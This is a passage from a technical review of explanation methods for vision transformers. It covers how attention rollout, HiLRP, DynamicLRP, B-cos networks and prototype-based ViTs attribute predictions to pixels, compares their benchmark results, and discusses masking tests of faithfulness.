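| Swin | Attention in shifted windows | Each matrix covers one window, and merging changes the number of tokens |
| PVT | Smaller grid of keys and values | The matrices aren't square, so one can't add the identity or multiply them in sequence |
| MaxViT | Alternating local and spaced-out attention | Successive matrices cover different groups of tokens |
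| EfficientViT | Linear attention | There is no stored matrix and no softmax |
| MobileViT-v2 | One attention weight per token | There is no matrix between pairs of tokens |

None of the five has a class token either, which rollout also needs.

One could extend rollout to some of these models. For Swin, one could place each block's window matrices inside one large matrix and add a 784×3,136 matrix for the first merging step. The merging matrix would need a single number for how much each of the four tokens contributes to the merged one. The learned merging weights differ between channels and can be negative, so choosing these numbers would require a further assumption.

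New methods still assume a plain ViT. Buratti and colleagues define GradSkip for attention matrices that cover the same $n$ patches in every layer. To divide relevance between attention and the skip connection, GradSkip also multiplies the previous layer's output elementwise by the gradient of the current layer's output, but these differ in size wherever the patch grid shrinks.

Gradient and perturbation methods run on every design, but they work better on some than others. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each of eight architectures. The rank correlation between pairs of architectures averaged only 0.35, and it was 0.17 for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Plain gradients, for example, scored 0.82 on ResNet-50 but 0.62 on Swin-B, about the same as a random point.

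VarGrad maps the variance of the gradients across several noisy copies of an image. It was far less stable on Swin-B (instability score 73.5) than on PVT-v2 (0.86), mostly because of a few extreme images. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that noise makes tokens cross the borders of Swin's windows. This is doubtful, because noise changes pixel values without moving tokens.

### Grad-CAM with a final feature map

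Grad-CAM benefits most from the restored pyramid. On Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, its most relevant pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in practically every image. Its results are much weaker on the stricter test of how much relevance falls inside the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18:

| Method | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
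|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

About half of Grad-CAM's relevance lies outside the object even on the models that suit it. One reason is the coarse 7×7 final grid, which leaves visible square blocks in the enlarged maps. PVT and MaxViT show these blocks too and have no shifted windows, so Swin's shifted windows don't cause them.

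On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM often misses the object completely, although the network has a final feature map for it to use. In the paper on HiLRP, their relevance method, Nishankar and colleagues wrongly say that linear attention leaves no such map. In the August benchmark, largely the same group checked the network and found a 7×7 map, the same size as Swin's, and Cai and colleagues describe a full pyramid of feature maps.

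A better explanation from the benchmark is that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varies much less between locations than Swin's does. Over 20 images, the coefficient of variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which gives every location information from the whole image. But ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also mix information globally, and Grad-CAM still scores 0.93 and 1.00 on them in the Pointing Game. Global mixing therefore can't be the whole cause, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the flat features are responsible.

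### Four types of operation

LRP could in principle explain all of these models, but someone would have to derive rules for each new layer. Nishankar and colleagues try to avoid this in HiLRP, a September 2026 preprint. They argue that hierarchical ViTs mostly rearrange the same few operations, so one rule for each type of operation is enough.

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, pooling | Divide relevance by contribution, using the gamma rule |
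| Product of activations | Queries times keys, attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant and give the other all the relevance |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm, the denominator in linear attention | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, cutting windows, cyclic shifts, concatenation | Move each relevance value back to where its activation came from |

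HiLRP mostly uses familiar rules. For attention, it uses CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant. In the HiLRP paper's ablation, CP-LRP kept more of the total relevance than AttnLRP's softmax rule. The new claim is that these rules also cover the operations that make a ViT hierarchical.

In a Swin block with shifted windows, relevance that reaches a token after the attention step goes to the values of the tokens in the same window, in proportion to their contributions. HiLRP then reverses the cyclic shift, so each value returns to its place on the grid, and continues through the LayerNorm with the standard deviation held constant. The attention mask needs no rule, because masked tokens have practically zero attention weight and so get practically zero relevance. Swin's learned relative position bias, which is added to the raw attention scores, gets no relevance because CP-LRP passes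 no relevance to the scores.

Linear attention is similar in that its output is a weighted sum of the values when the queries, keys and denominator are held constant. Holding them constant also avoids AttnLRP's dependence on the order of multiplication.

Nishankar and colleagues prove that a chain of steps conserves relevance if each step does, so a model can combine the four types in any order. They conclude that a new model built from these types needs only a label for each layer, not a new derivation. In a high-precision reference program, the conservation errors were below $10^{-11}$ for the seven kinds of attention they checked.

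But small losses also accumulate. If each of 24 steps loses 3% of the relevance, for example to biases, only 48% reaches the pixels.

### Passing relevance through patch merging

Patch merging, the patch embedding and PVT's reduction of the key grid all collect a neighbourhood of tokens into one long vector (a reindexing) and multiply it by a learned matrix (a linear map). Some also normalize the vector between these two steps.

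In a simple example, one output channel of a merging layer combines four patches with one activation each. The activations are (2, 1, 1, 0), the weights are (1, 0.5, −1, 1), and the merged token has relevance 5. The patches contribute 2, 0.5, −1 and 0, so the output is 1.5. HiLRP's published formula for this step is the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative weights. The remaining contributions are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, which sum to 2.5. The first patch gets 2/2.5 of the relevance and the second gets 0.5/2.5, so the patch relevances are (4, 1, 0, 0).

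| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=0.25$ | 5.88 | 1.47 | −2.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportional | 6.67 | 1.67 | −3.33 | 0 | 5 |

All three rules conserve relevance, so we can't choose between them on that basis. The choice matters because HiLRP's software uses the gamma rule instead of the published formula, and therefore gives the third patch negative relevance when the formula gives it none. The formula's simple interpretation also depends on non-negative activations. Swin normalizes the long vector before multiplying it, so many entries are negative, and the $z^+$ rule can divide by a sum close to zero.

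In a convolution, neighbourhoods can overlap, so one token can contribute to several outputs. HiLRP adds up the shares the token gets from each of them. Nishankar and colleagues give EfficientViT as an example, saying it shrinks its keys and values with a convolution that moves two tokens at a time. Cai and colleagues describe no such reduction inside attention, only convolutions that combine nearby tokens and separate layers that shrink the grid between stages. The rule is the same either way, since a convolution is linear.

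### Localization on ten architectures

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on ten architectures: two CNNs, two plain ViTs and six hierarchical or hybrid ViTs. The table shows the Pointing Game scores of five methods on the eight ViTs. In the hierarchical columns, "AttnLRP" means that the existing software ran without rules for those models' new operations.

| Model | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP |
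|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

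HiLRP has the highest average over these models, at 0.91, followed by AttnLRP at 0.88. It is clearly useful on PVT, MaxViT and EfficientViT. But several of the paper's stronger claims don't match its own results:

- The abstract contrasts HiLRP's 0.97 on EfficientViT-B2 with 0.55 "for competing methods". Only Grad-CAM scored 0.55. AttnLRP scored 0.93 and SmoothGrad 0.92.
- The text calls HiLRP the only method defined on every ViT in the comparison. AttnLRP and all the gradient, Grad-CAM and perturbation methods also have a score for each.
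- The text reports that HiLRP varies least between architectures. Its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range only from 0.80 to 0.90.
- The text gives MobileViT-v2 as HiLRP's weakest model. Its score there is 0.86, but on ViT-B it is 0.70.

AttnLRP beat HiLRP on ViT-B, Swin-B and MobileViT-v2. The difference on Swin-B is only 0.02, or two of the 100 images the paper reports using. That sample size is uncertain because ten of the baseline methods have the same scores on all eight shared architectures as in the August benchmark, which reports using 1,000 images. The two papers probably present the same runs, so at least one of the stated sample sizes may be wrong.

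A separate test supports HiLRP on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM and 0.32 for SmoothGrad. On the small Swin-T, HiLRP and Grad-CAM were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.52. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the closest competitor, so it doesn't show whether HiLRP's additional rules improve the correlation with Shapley values.

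HiLRP's maps for Swin-T also follow the image when it moves. When photographs were shifted by whole windows, the maps from before and after had a rank correlation of about 0.90 after correcting for the shift, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Perfect agreement isn't expected, because Swin's window masks stay fixed to the edges of the image and the model's output changes slightly.

### How much of the logit reaches the pixels

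The main argument for HiLRP is that its relevance scores split the logit among the pixels. To test this, Nishankar and colleagues divided the total relevance of all pixels by the logit, so a ratio of 1 means exact conservation.

| Model | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

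AttnLRP's relevance scores sum to zero on four of the five models and to more than three times the logit on the fifth, but its heatmaps locate objects well on all five.

The zeros arise because the AttnLRP software doesn't repair some of the normalization layers in hierarchical models, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to AttnLRP. The August benchmark, by the same authors, excluded AttnLRP on these models because results from the software's generic fallback "would not represent AttnLRP". Repairing every normalization layer might be enough to remove the zeros, and comparing HiLRP with the repaired AttnLRP would show how much HiLRP's other rules add.

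HiLRP's own heatmaps sum to much less than the logit. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the logit is missing. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that conservation is only approximate at the pixels and put the sums between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, although two of the five are below one sixth. They attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. Biases probably contribute too, since the rules don't pass on the relevance assigned to them. Running the models with all biases set to zero, as Arras and colleagues recommend for testing LRP software, would show how much of the loss is due to biases.

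Because some relevance is missing, a patch's share of the map may differ from its share of the logit. If the logit is 10 and the pixel scores sum to 1.3, a patch with a score of 0.65 has half of the remaining relevance but may have contributed more or less than half of the logit. Multiplying all scores by 10/1.3 would restore the total, but this assumes that the lost relevance belongs to the patches in the same proportions.

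According to the paper's method section, conservation holds for every value of $\gamma$, but the limitations section restricts this to Swin and PVT. On EfficientViT-B2, the total grows sharply as $\gamma$ approaches zero and recovers only at the largest value tested. According to the limitations section, the total on this model is still too high at the default setting, which is hard to reconcile with the measured sum of 0.35. EfficientViT also needs a lower value for its convolutions, 0.05 instead of 0.25, so the method still requires some tuning for individual architectures.

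### Models outside the four types

Nishankar and colleagues leave MobileViT-v2 out of the conservation results because they consider it only partly covered. Its attention fits the four types, but they say three other parts need new rules: convolutions that treat each channel separately, gates that scale whole channels, and a normalization over the entire image.

The first two exceptions are odd because the paper already covers both. A convolution within one channel is a linear map, and the section on shrinking the grid gives a rule for it. The definition of normalization and gating explicitly includes channel gates. If these parts still need more work, labelling each layer with one of four types is less automatic than the paper suggests.

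MobileViT's normalization is difficult to handle because it subtracts a mean taken over all locations, whereas LayerNorm uses the mean of one token's own entries. Suppose a channel has values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 at four locations. Subtracting the mean of 1 gives 3, −1, −1 and −1 (before division), so the values at the last three locations now come entirely from the first. A conserving rule must send their relevance back through the mean, which spreads relevance over the whole image. Holding the mean constant made localization worse without improving conservation.

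They also exclude state-space models, which process tokens in sequence and update a running memory instead of comparing tokens through attention. They expect these models to need a fifth rule, but whether that is true depends on how finely one divides the computation. Each update consists of products and sums, since it multiplies the memory by one factor and the new input by another, then adds the results.

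### Rules for elementary operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) uses this finer division. Its method, DynamicLRP, gives a rule to each elementary operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of to each layer. PyTorch already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward and applies its own rules, so users don't have to modify the model or label its layers.

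The graph doesn't store every value LRP needs. For $c=a+b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to split the relevance of $c$ between them. DynamicLRP postpones the split. It follows both branches back to the nearest operations that did store their values, recalculates $a$ and $b$ from there, and passes relevance down the steps it skipped. Lee and Millan Arias call each postponed calculation a promise.

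For addition, DynamicLRP proposes dividing relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute size. If $c = a + b$, with $a=3$, $b=1$ and a relevance of 8 for $c$, then $a$ gets 6 and $b$ gets 2. HiLRP, in contrast, keeps large contributions of opposite sign at skip connections. Like the rescaling of Chefer and colleagues, DynamicLRP's rule gives more stable values but doesn't show when an update opposed the output.

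DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models. One of these models was Mamba, a state-space model, in which only 24 instances of one splitting operation lacked a rule. This suggests that state-space models don't need a special mixing rule at the level of individual operations. However, coverage means only that a rule exists for each operation. Lee and Millan Arias tested the faithfulness of the resulting scores on four models, not including Mamba.

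On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the LeRF and MoRF masking curves. The tie is unsurprising because DynamicLRP was set to follow AttnLRP's recommendations for ViTs, including bypassing the softmax. It shows that DynamicLRP, the more general software, can reproduce the results of specialized software, not that its rules are better. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used more memory, at 1.6 GB against 0.96 GB.

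None of the 15 models is a hierarchical ViT, so DynamicLRP's performance on Swin or PVT is unknown. Its list of operations lacks the cyclic shift, which should be easy to add because DynamicLRP reuses the ordinary gradient step for operations that only rearrange numbers. The list also lacks MobileViT's normalization, for which HiLRP has no satisfactory rule either.

Working with smaller operations also has a drawback. If a programmer writes LayerNorm as a separate mean, subtraction, square root and division, DynamicLRP applies four rules instead of one, and the results may differ. Similarly, in an example from You et al., the scores for a product of three numbers depend on which two the program multiplies first. HiLRP avoids the LayerNorm problem by treating each normalization layer as a unit, but someone has to identify every such layer in each new model.

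## Networks built to produce their own heatmaps

LRP explains a network that has already been trained, so someone must choose a rule for every operation, and different rules can give different heatmaps. *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed changing the CNN itself so that the calculation behind each class score also divides that score among the pixels. Böhle, Singh and colleagues extended this design to ViTs in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). Prototype-based ViTs instead score an image by comparing its patches with learned reference vectors.

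### The B-cos unit

An ordinary neuron multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos neuron first scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and then multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B=1$ this is a linear neuron. A larger $B$ suppresses the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. The ImageNet models use $B=2$.

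For a unit with inputs $x=(3,4)$ and weights $\hat w=(0.96,0.28)$, the product $\hat w\cdot x$ is 2.88 + 1.12 = 4. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, and with $B=2$ the output is 4·0.8 = 3.2. Multiplying the weights by 0.8 gives effective weights of (0.768, 0.224). The two inputs contribute 0.768·3 = 2.304 and 0.224·4 = 0.896, which sum to 3.2.

The output cannot exceed the length of the input, here 5, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which pushes the weights toward patterns typical of that class. According to *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the design to image generators, a large $B$ and a clearly non-zero output together imply a cosine close to 1. The weights that produced the output then resemble the input pattern.

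### One linear map for the whole network

A B-cos layer with input $a_j$ computes $\tilde W_j(a_j)\,a_j$, where $\tilde W_j(a_j)$ is the layer's weight matrix with each row multiplied by its cosine factor. Once an image has passed through the network, all these factors are known numbers. The layers' matrices can therefore be multiplied into one:

$$f(x)=\tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x,\qquad f_c(x)=\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$$

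The heatmap for class $c$ consists of the terms $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$. If no layer adds a bias, these terms sum exactly to the logit, so conservation holds without a separate propagation rule.

However, an exact sum is easy to get. For any function $f$, the weights $w(x)=f(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$ satisfy $w(x)\cdot x=f(x)$, but they split the score among pixels in proportion to squared brightness, whatever the network computes. Networks of rectified units without biases also reduce exactly to $W(x)\,x$. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends B-cos to networks that process graphs, points out that the weights in these bias-free rectified networks generally don't align with the input. The case for B-cos therefore depends on alignment as well as the exact sum.

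Böhle and colleagues show this alignment by drawing the row of $W(x)$ for a class as a colour picture, which often looks like the object. To make this possible, they encode each pixel with six numbers: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. With the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute to a logit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 made the maps much better at locating objects but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

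An exact map can still be hard to interpret. Some of Böhle and colleagues' CNNs gave every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image, then used the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, so they highlighted the image border instead of the object. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that training did less to push the wrong classes' logits far below zero.

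### What changes in a Vision Transformer

| Part of the ViT | B-cos version | Role in the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers and attention output projection | B-cos layers | Weights times cosine factors |
| Queries, keys and values | Linear layers without biases | Only the value matrix appears |
| Softmax attention | Unchanged | Attention weights act as fixed numbers |
| LayerNorm | No learned shift | The standard deviation acts as a fixed number |
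| Position vectors | Unchanged | They receive their own share of the logit |

Attention needs little change because its output is already a matrix of attention weights times the values. Böhle and colleagues tried B-cos layers to compute the queries, keys and values, but ordinary linear layers worked better.

A B-cos ViT's heatmap treats the attention weights and standard deviations as fixed, as CP-LRP and LibraGrad do in an ordinary ViT. Like CP-LRP, it therefore gives a patch no relevance for its effect on the attention weights.

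As in LRP, part of the logit is attributed to the position vectors, so the pixel contributions alone generally don't add up to the full logit. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it didn't make the maps less interpretable. They leave a ViT without position vectors to future work.

### Training from scratch or converting a finished network

The first B-cos ViTs had to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) start from a pretrained network instead. They show that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and added biases. Even to use the six-number pixel encoding, they only need to split the first layer's weights into positive and negative halves, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. They then set $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero, and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy.

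Besides making the sum exact, removing the biases improved localization in a converted ResNet-18, a small CNN. The localization score was 47.2% with biases and 87.6% without them, with practically the same accuracy.

The grid pointing game tests localization by placing photographs of different classes side by side and measuring how much of the positive relevance for each class falls on that class's photograph. For ViTs, Böhle and colleagues used four photographs per grid, so rollout, which gives the same heatmap for every class, scores 25% on average. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and localization in percent. ViT-C models embed the patches with four convolutional layers.

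| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos from scratch | Accuracy, converted | Localization, B-cos from scratch | Localization, Integrated Gradients on ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 41.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 41.8 |
| ViT-C-Tiny | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 86.8 | 40.4 |
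| ViT-C-Small | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 41.5 |
| ViT-C-Base | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 42.0 |
| ViT-C-Large | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 42.0 |

The smallest ViT lost 10 points of accuracy when trained from scratch as a B-cos model, but only 1 when converted. Arya and colleagues report that converted models locate objects about as well as those trained from scratch. For the Tiny and Small ViTs, 10 epochs of fine-tuning were enough to match the accuracy that B-cos training from scratch reached in 90. ViT-Large needed 66 epochs, and the two largest ViT-C models never matched the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch.

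The convolutional layers improved localization by 12 to 17 points. Böhle and colleagues suggest that these layers give attention more meaningful features to compare, so it is less likely to mix patches that look alike but belong to different things.

These results are a few years old, and they probably understate how much accuracy a strong modern model would lose, because the ordinary ViTs were trained for only 90 epochs. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-50 that had been trained with a longer and better recipe, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. B-cos versions of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, lost 4 to 5 points. The localization comparison is also too easy, because Integrated Gradients is a weak method on ViTs. Comparing against LibraGrad or AttnLRP on the ordinary models would be more informative.

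The accuracy results are less favourable in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), which tested a B-cos ViT-Base on 11 datasets. The model reached 93.1% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet but 75.1% on bird species and 59.2% on aircraft models. It averaged 83.2%, compared with 93.7% for the best existing part-based ViT of the same size. That ViT builds on features from a large pretrained model, so pretraining probably explains some of the difference. The comparison includes no ordinary ViT, so it cannot isolate the effect of the B-cos design on accuracy.

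### An exact sum for one image

The main objection to B-cos explanations is that $W(x)$ describes the calculation for a single image. If the image changes by $\delta$, the matrix changes too:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=W(x)\,\delta+\big[W(x+\delta)-W(x)\big](x+\delta)$$

The heatmap contains no information about the second term. In the two-input unit, raising the second input from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 3.2 to 3.14, although its positive effective weight of 0.224 implies a rise to about 3.42. The output falls because the larger second input widens the angle between $x$ and the weights, which lowers the cosine.

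| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.30 | 0.90 | 3.20 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 3.46 | −0.26 | 3.20 |
| Fall in the output if the input is set to zero | 2.89 | 0.44 | 3.32 |

The B-cos contributions and gradient times input both sum exactly to the output, but they give different signs to the second input's effect. Neither predicts the effect of removing an input. In a network of rectified units, $W(x)$ is also the gradient, so it does predict the effect of very small changes. B-cos networks with $B>1$ lose this property but gain better alignment.

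*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), an essay on how transformers build a new transformation for each input, likewise cautions that studying these transformations doesn't give a complete causal explanation of an output. A defender of B-cos could reply that the map is meant to explain what the network computed for this image, and does so without approximation. That reply is fair if the user wants to know how the output was calculated. But a doctor who asks whether a scan artifact caused a diagnosis usually wants to know what the model would have predicted without the artifact.

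*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well contributions predict the effects of removing "concepts" inside B-cos networks. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each internal feature vector as a combination of a few learned concepts chosen from thousands. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so the logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum over pixels. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit faster than deleting them in the order given by gradients or other standard importance measures. This suggests that contributions help predict the effects of removal, at least for concepts.

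FaCT also addresses a limitation of all heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what the network recognized there. In one example, a B-cos network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. The pixel maps didn't explain the mistake, but the concept contributions showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits. Adding the concepts lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos models, including the ViTs.

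### Prototype-based ViTs

ProtoPNet, a 2019 design for CNNs, learns several prototypes for each class. A prototype is a vector meant to represent a typical part, such as the head of a cardinal. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, adapt the design to ViTs. The network compares each final patch token $z_j$ with each prototype $p_i$ and keeps only the highest similarity:

$$s_i=\max_j\,\mathrm{Sim}(z_j,p_i),\qquad f_c=\sum_{i\in c}s_i-0.5\sum_{i\notin c}s_i$$

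Suppose there are two classes with one prototype each, and the highest similarities are 3 for the cardinal prototype and 1 for the bunting. The scores are 3 − 0.5·1 = 2.5 for "cardinal" and 1 − 0.5·3 = −0.5 for "bunting". The heatmap is the grid of similarities to one prototype, enlarged to image size. It shows every patch's similarity, although only the highest affects the score.

When Xue and colleagues put ProtoPNet directly on a ViT, the prototypes often responded to the background. ProtoPFormer therefore uses attention rollout to select likely foreground tokens and discards the rest before the last layer. During training, it penalizes prototypes whose similarities are spread out and prototypes of the same class that respond to the same place. It also compares a second set of prototypes, which represent whole objects, with the class token, and the final score combines both sets. With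 the small ViT DeiT-S, this gave 84.9% accuracy on bird species, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary model.

The similarity map explains only the last step of the computation. It shows that the token at a given position resembles a prototype, but not which pixels caused the resemblance, because attention has already mixed information from the whole image into that token. The training penalty makes the maps compact but doesn't prevent this mixing. As Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note, the feature extractor in such models remains uninterpretable. Tracing the similarity back through the earlier layers would still require a method like LRP.

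Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran each explained region through the network without the other patches, so that its tokens contained only its own content. They also retrained the last layers under this restriction, because the original network had never seen isolated regions. In a separate test, they replaced a region's pixels with the image's mean colour and measured how much of the region's evidence remained. The table shows the results on bird species, in percent.

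| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, isolated regions | Accuracy, isolated and retrained | Evidence left after masking the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a ViT | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |

Most of the evidence that ProtoPFormer attributes to a bird's head would therefore remain if the head were painted over. The accuracy loss depends partly on the regions used. ProtoViT, a later prototype-based model, reached 44.8% accuracy instead of 0.7% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it parts they had chosen themselves. But the masking test points to the same problem without isolating any tokens.

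The prototypes may also be less meaningful than they appear. ProtoPNet regularly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image, so that people can see what it represents. Xue and colleagues dropped this step, partly because it lowered accuracy on ViTs. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a manipulated ProtoViT that classified bird species with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from pictures of cars. A network can therefore classify accurately with prototypes even if "this looks like that" is an absurd description of its decision.

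Tomczyk and colleagues propose a stricter design, IsoPartFormer, which divides the object into six parts and processes each separately. Additional terms, one for each pair of parts, capture what two parts show together. The class score is the exact sum of these terms. On bird species, isolation lowered accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.9%. The parts' contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. (The paper's ablation gives 0.90 for what appears to be the same model.)

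This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than an exact sum. However, the explanation has one score per part or pair rather than per pixel. The network also uses features from a pretrained ViT to find the parts. The ViT presumably processed the whole image, so a part's boundaries can still depend on what lies outside it.

### Built-in explanations compared with later analysis

A built-in explanation is most attractive to someone who is about to train a model. Conversion makes it practical for someone who already has a model's weights and suitable training data, but it doesn't work for a model available only through a web service. Conversion also can't explain the past decisions of a deployed model. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier flagged a scan last month, a converted copy may flag the same scan for a different reason, and its heatmap would be exact only for the copy.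 LRP and gradient methods are less exact, but they analyse the network that made the decision.

Even for new models, built-in maps aren't always better. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compared them with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. In one set of experiments, the B-cos maps had a precision of 13.2% and an mIoU of 1.6%, against 14.1% and 15.6% for Grad-CAM. A version modified to remove artifacts from the maps raised the B-cos scores to 16.2% and 4.6%. The low mIoU probably reflects thin, scattered maps that cover little of the annotated area. Such maps can still be faithful, but they are harder to use for finding a lesion.

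Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 33 people tried to predict a model's decision from its explanation. They were right in 51.5% of cases with IsoPartFormer, 46.5% with ProtoViT, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer, another part-based ViT. The sample is small, but the result for PDiscoFormer suggests that building the explanation into a network doesn't by itself make its decisions easier to predict.

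## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

We generally don't know the correct heatmap for a trained classifier, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges, so we can't check other heatmaps against it. The training images have labels, but these don't show which pixels led the network to each answer.

Even when the computation is fully known, different definitions of an input's contribution can give different answers. For the function $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ at $(3, 4)$, Shapley values assign 0.8 to $x_1$ and −0.2 to $x_2$, while holding the denominator fixed assigns 0.6 and 0. Each answer is correct under its own definition, so a test can only check a property that someone has chosen in advance.

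In artificial tasks, researchers know which part of the image should determine the label, so they can partly check whether a heatmap is faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes images that contain both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, as they should. Nishankar and colleagues mention two larger synthetic datasets of this kind, FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI, but say that researchers have used them mainly with CNNs. The check is only partial because the network may have learned an unintended shortcut. For ordinary photographs, researchers rely on indirect tests.

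### Masking and unnatural images

If the model's confidence falls when we mask a patch, the patch may have contained evidence, or the masked image may look unlike anything in the training data. The result also depends on what replaces the patch. Jiang and colleagues describe how the first MoRF and LeRF tests used random noise, while later tests often use a blurred copy of the image to avoid adding sharp edges.

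*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows that masking tests can give random heatmaps high scores. Wu, Kang and colleagues removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet in the order given by Chefer and colleagues' original method, by raw attention, and by random numbers. With each map, ViT-Base had lost more than 0.9 of its confidence by the time 30% of the pixels were gone, so all three maps scored highly. Across whole datasets, random maps scored about as well as real methods on the older masking measures and beat some of them. This is probably because masking scattered pixels damages every part of the image.

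Testing both orders of removal largely corrects this. A random map gives the same curve on average whether one removes the pixels it scores highest or lowest first, so the area between the curves is about zero, as Achtibat and colleagues found. One order also isn't enough because a method's ranking can depend on which order is used. Of the ten methods Wu and colleagues compared, Integrated Gradients was the best on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and the worst on the one that removes the least relevant first.

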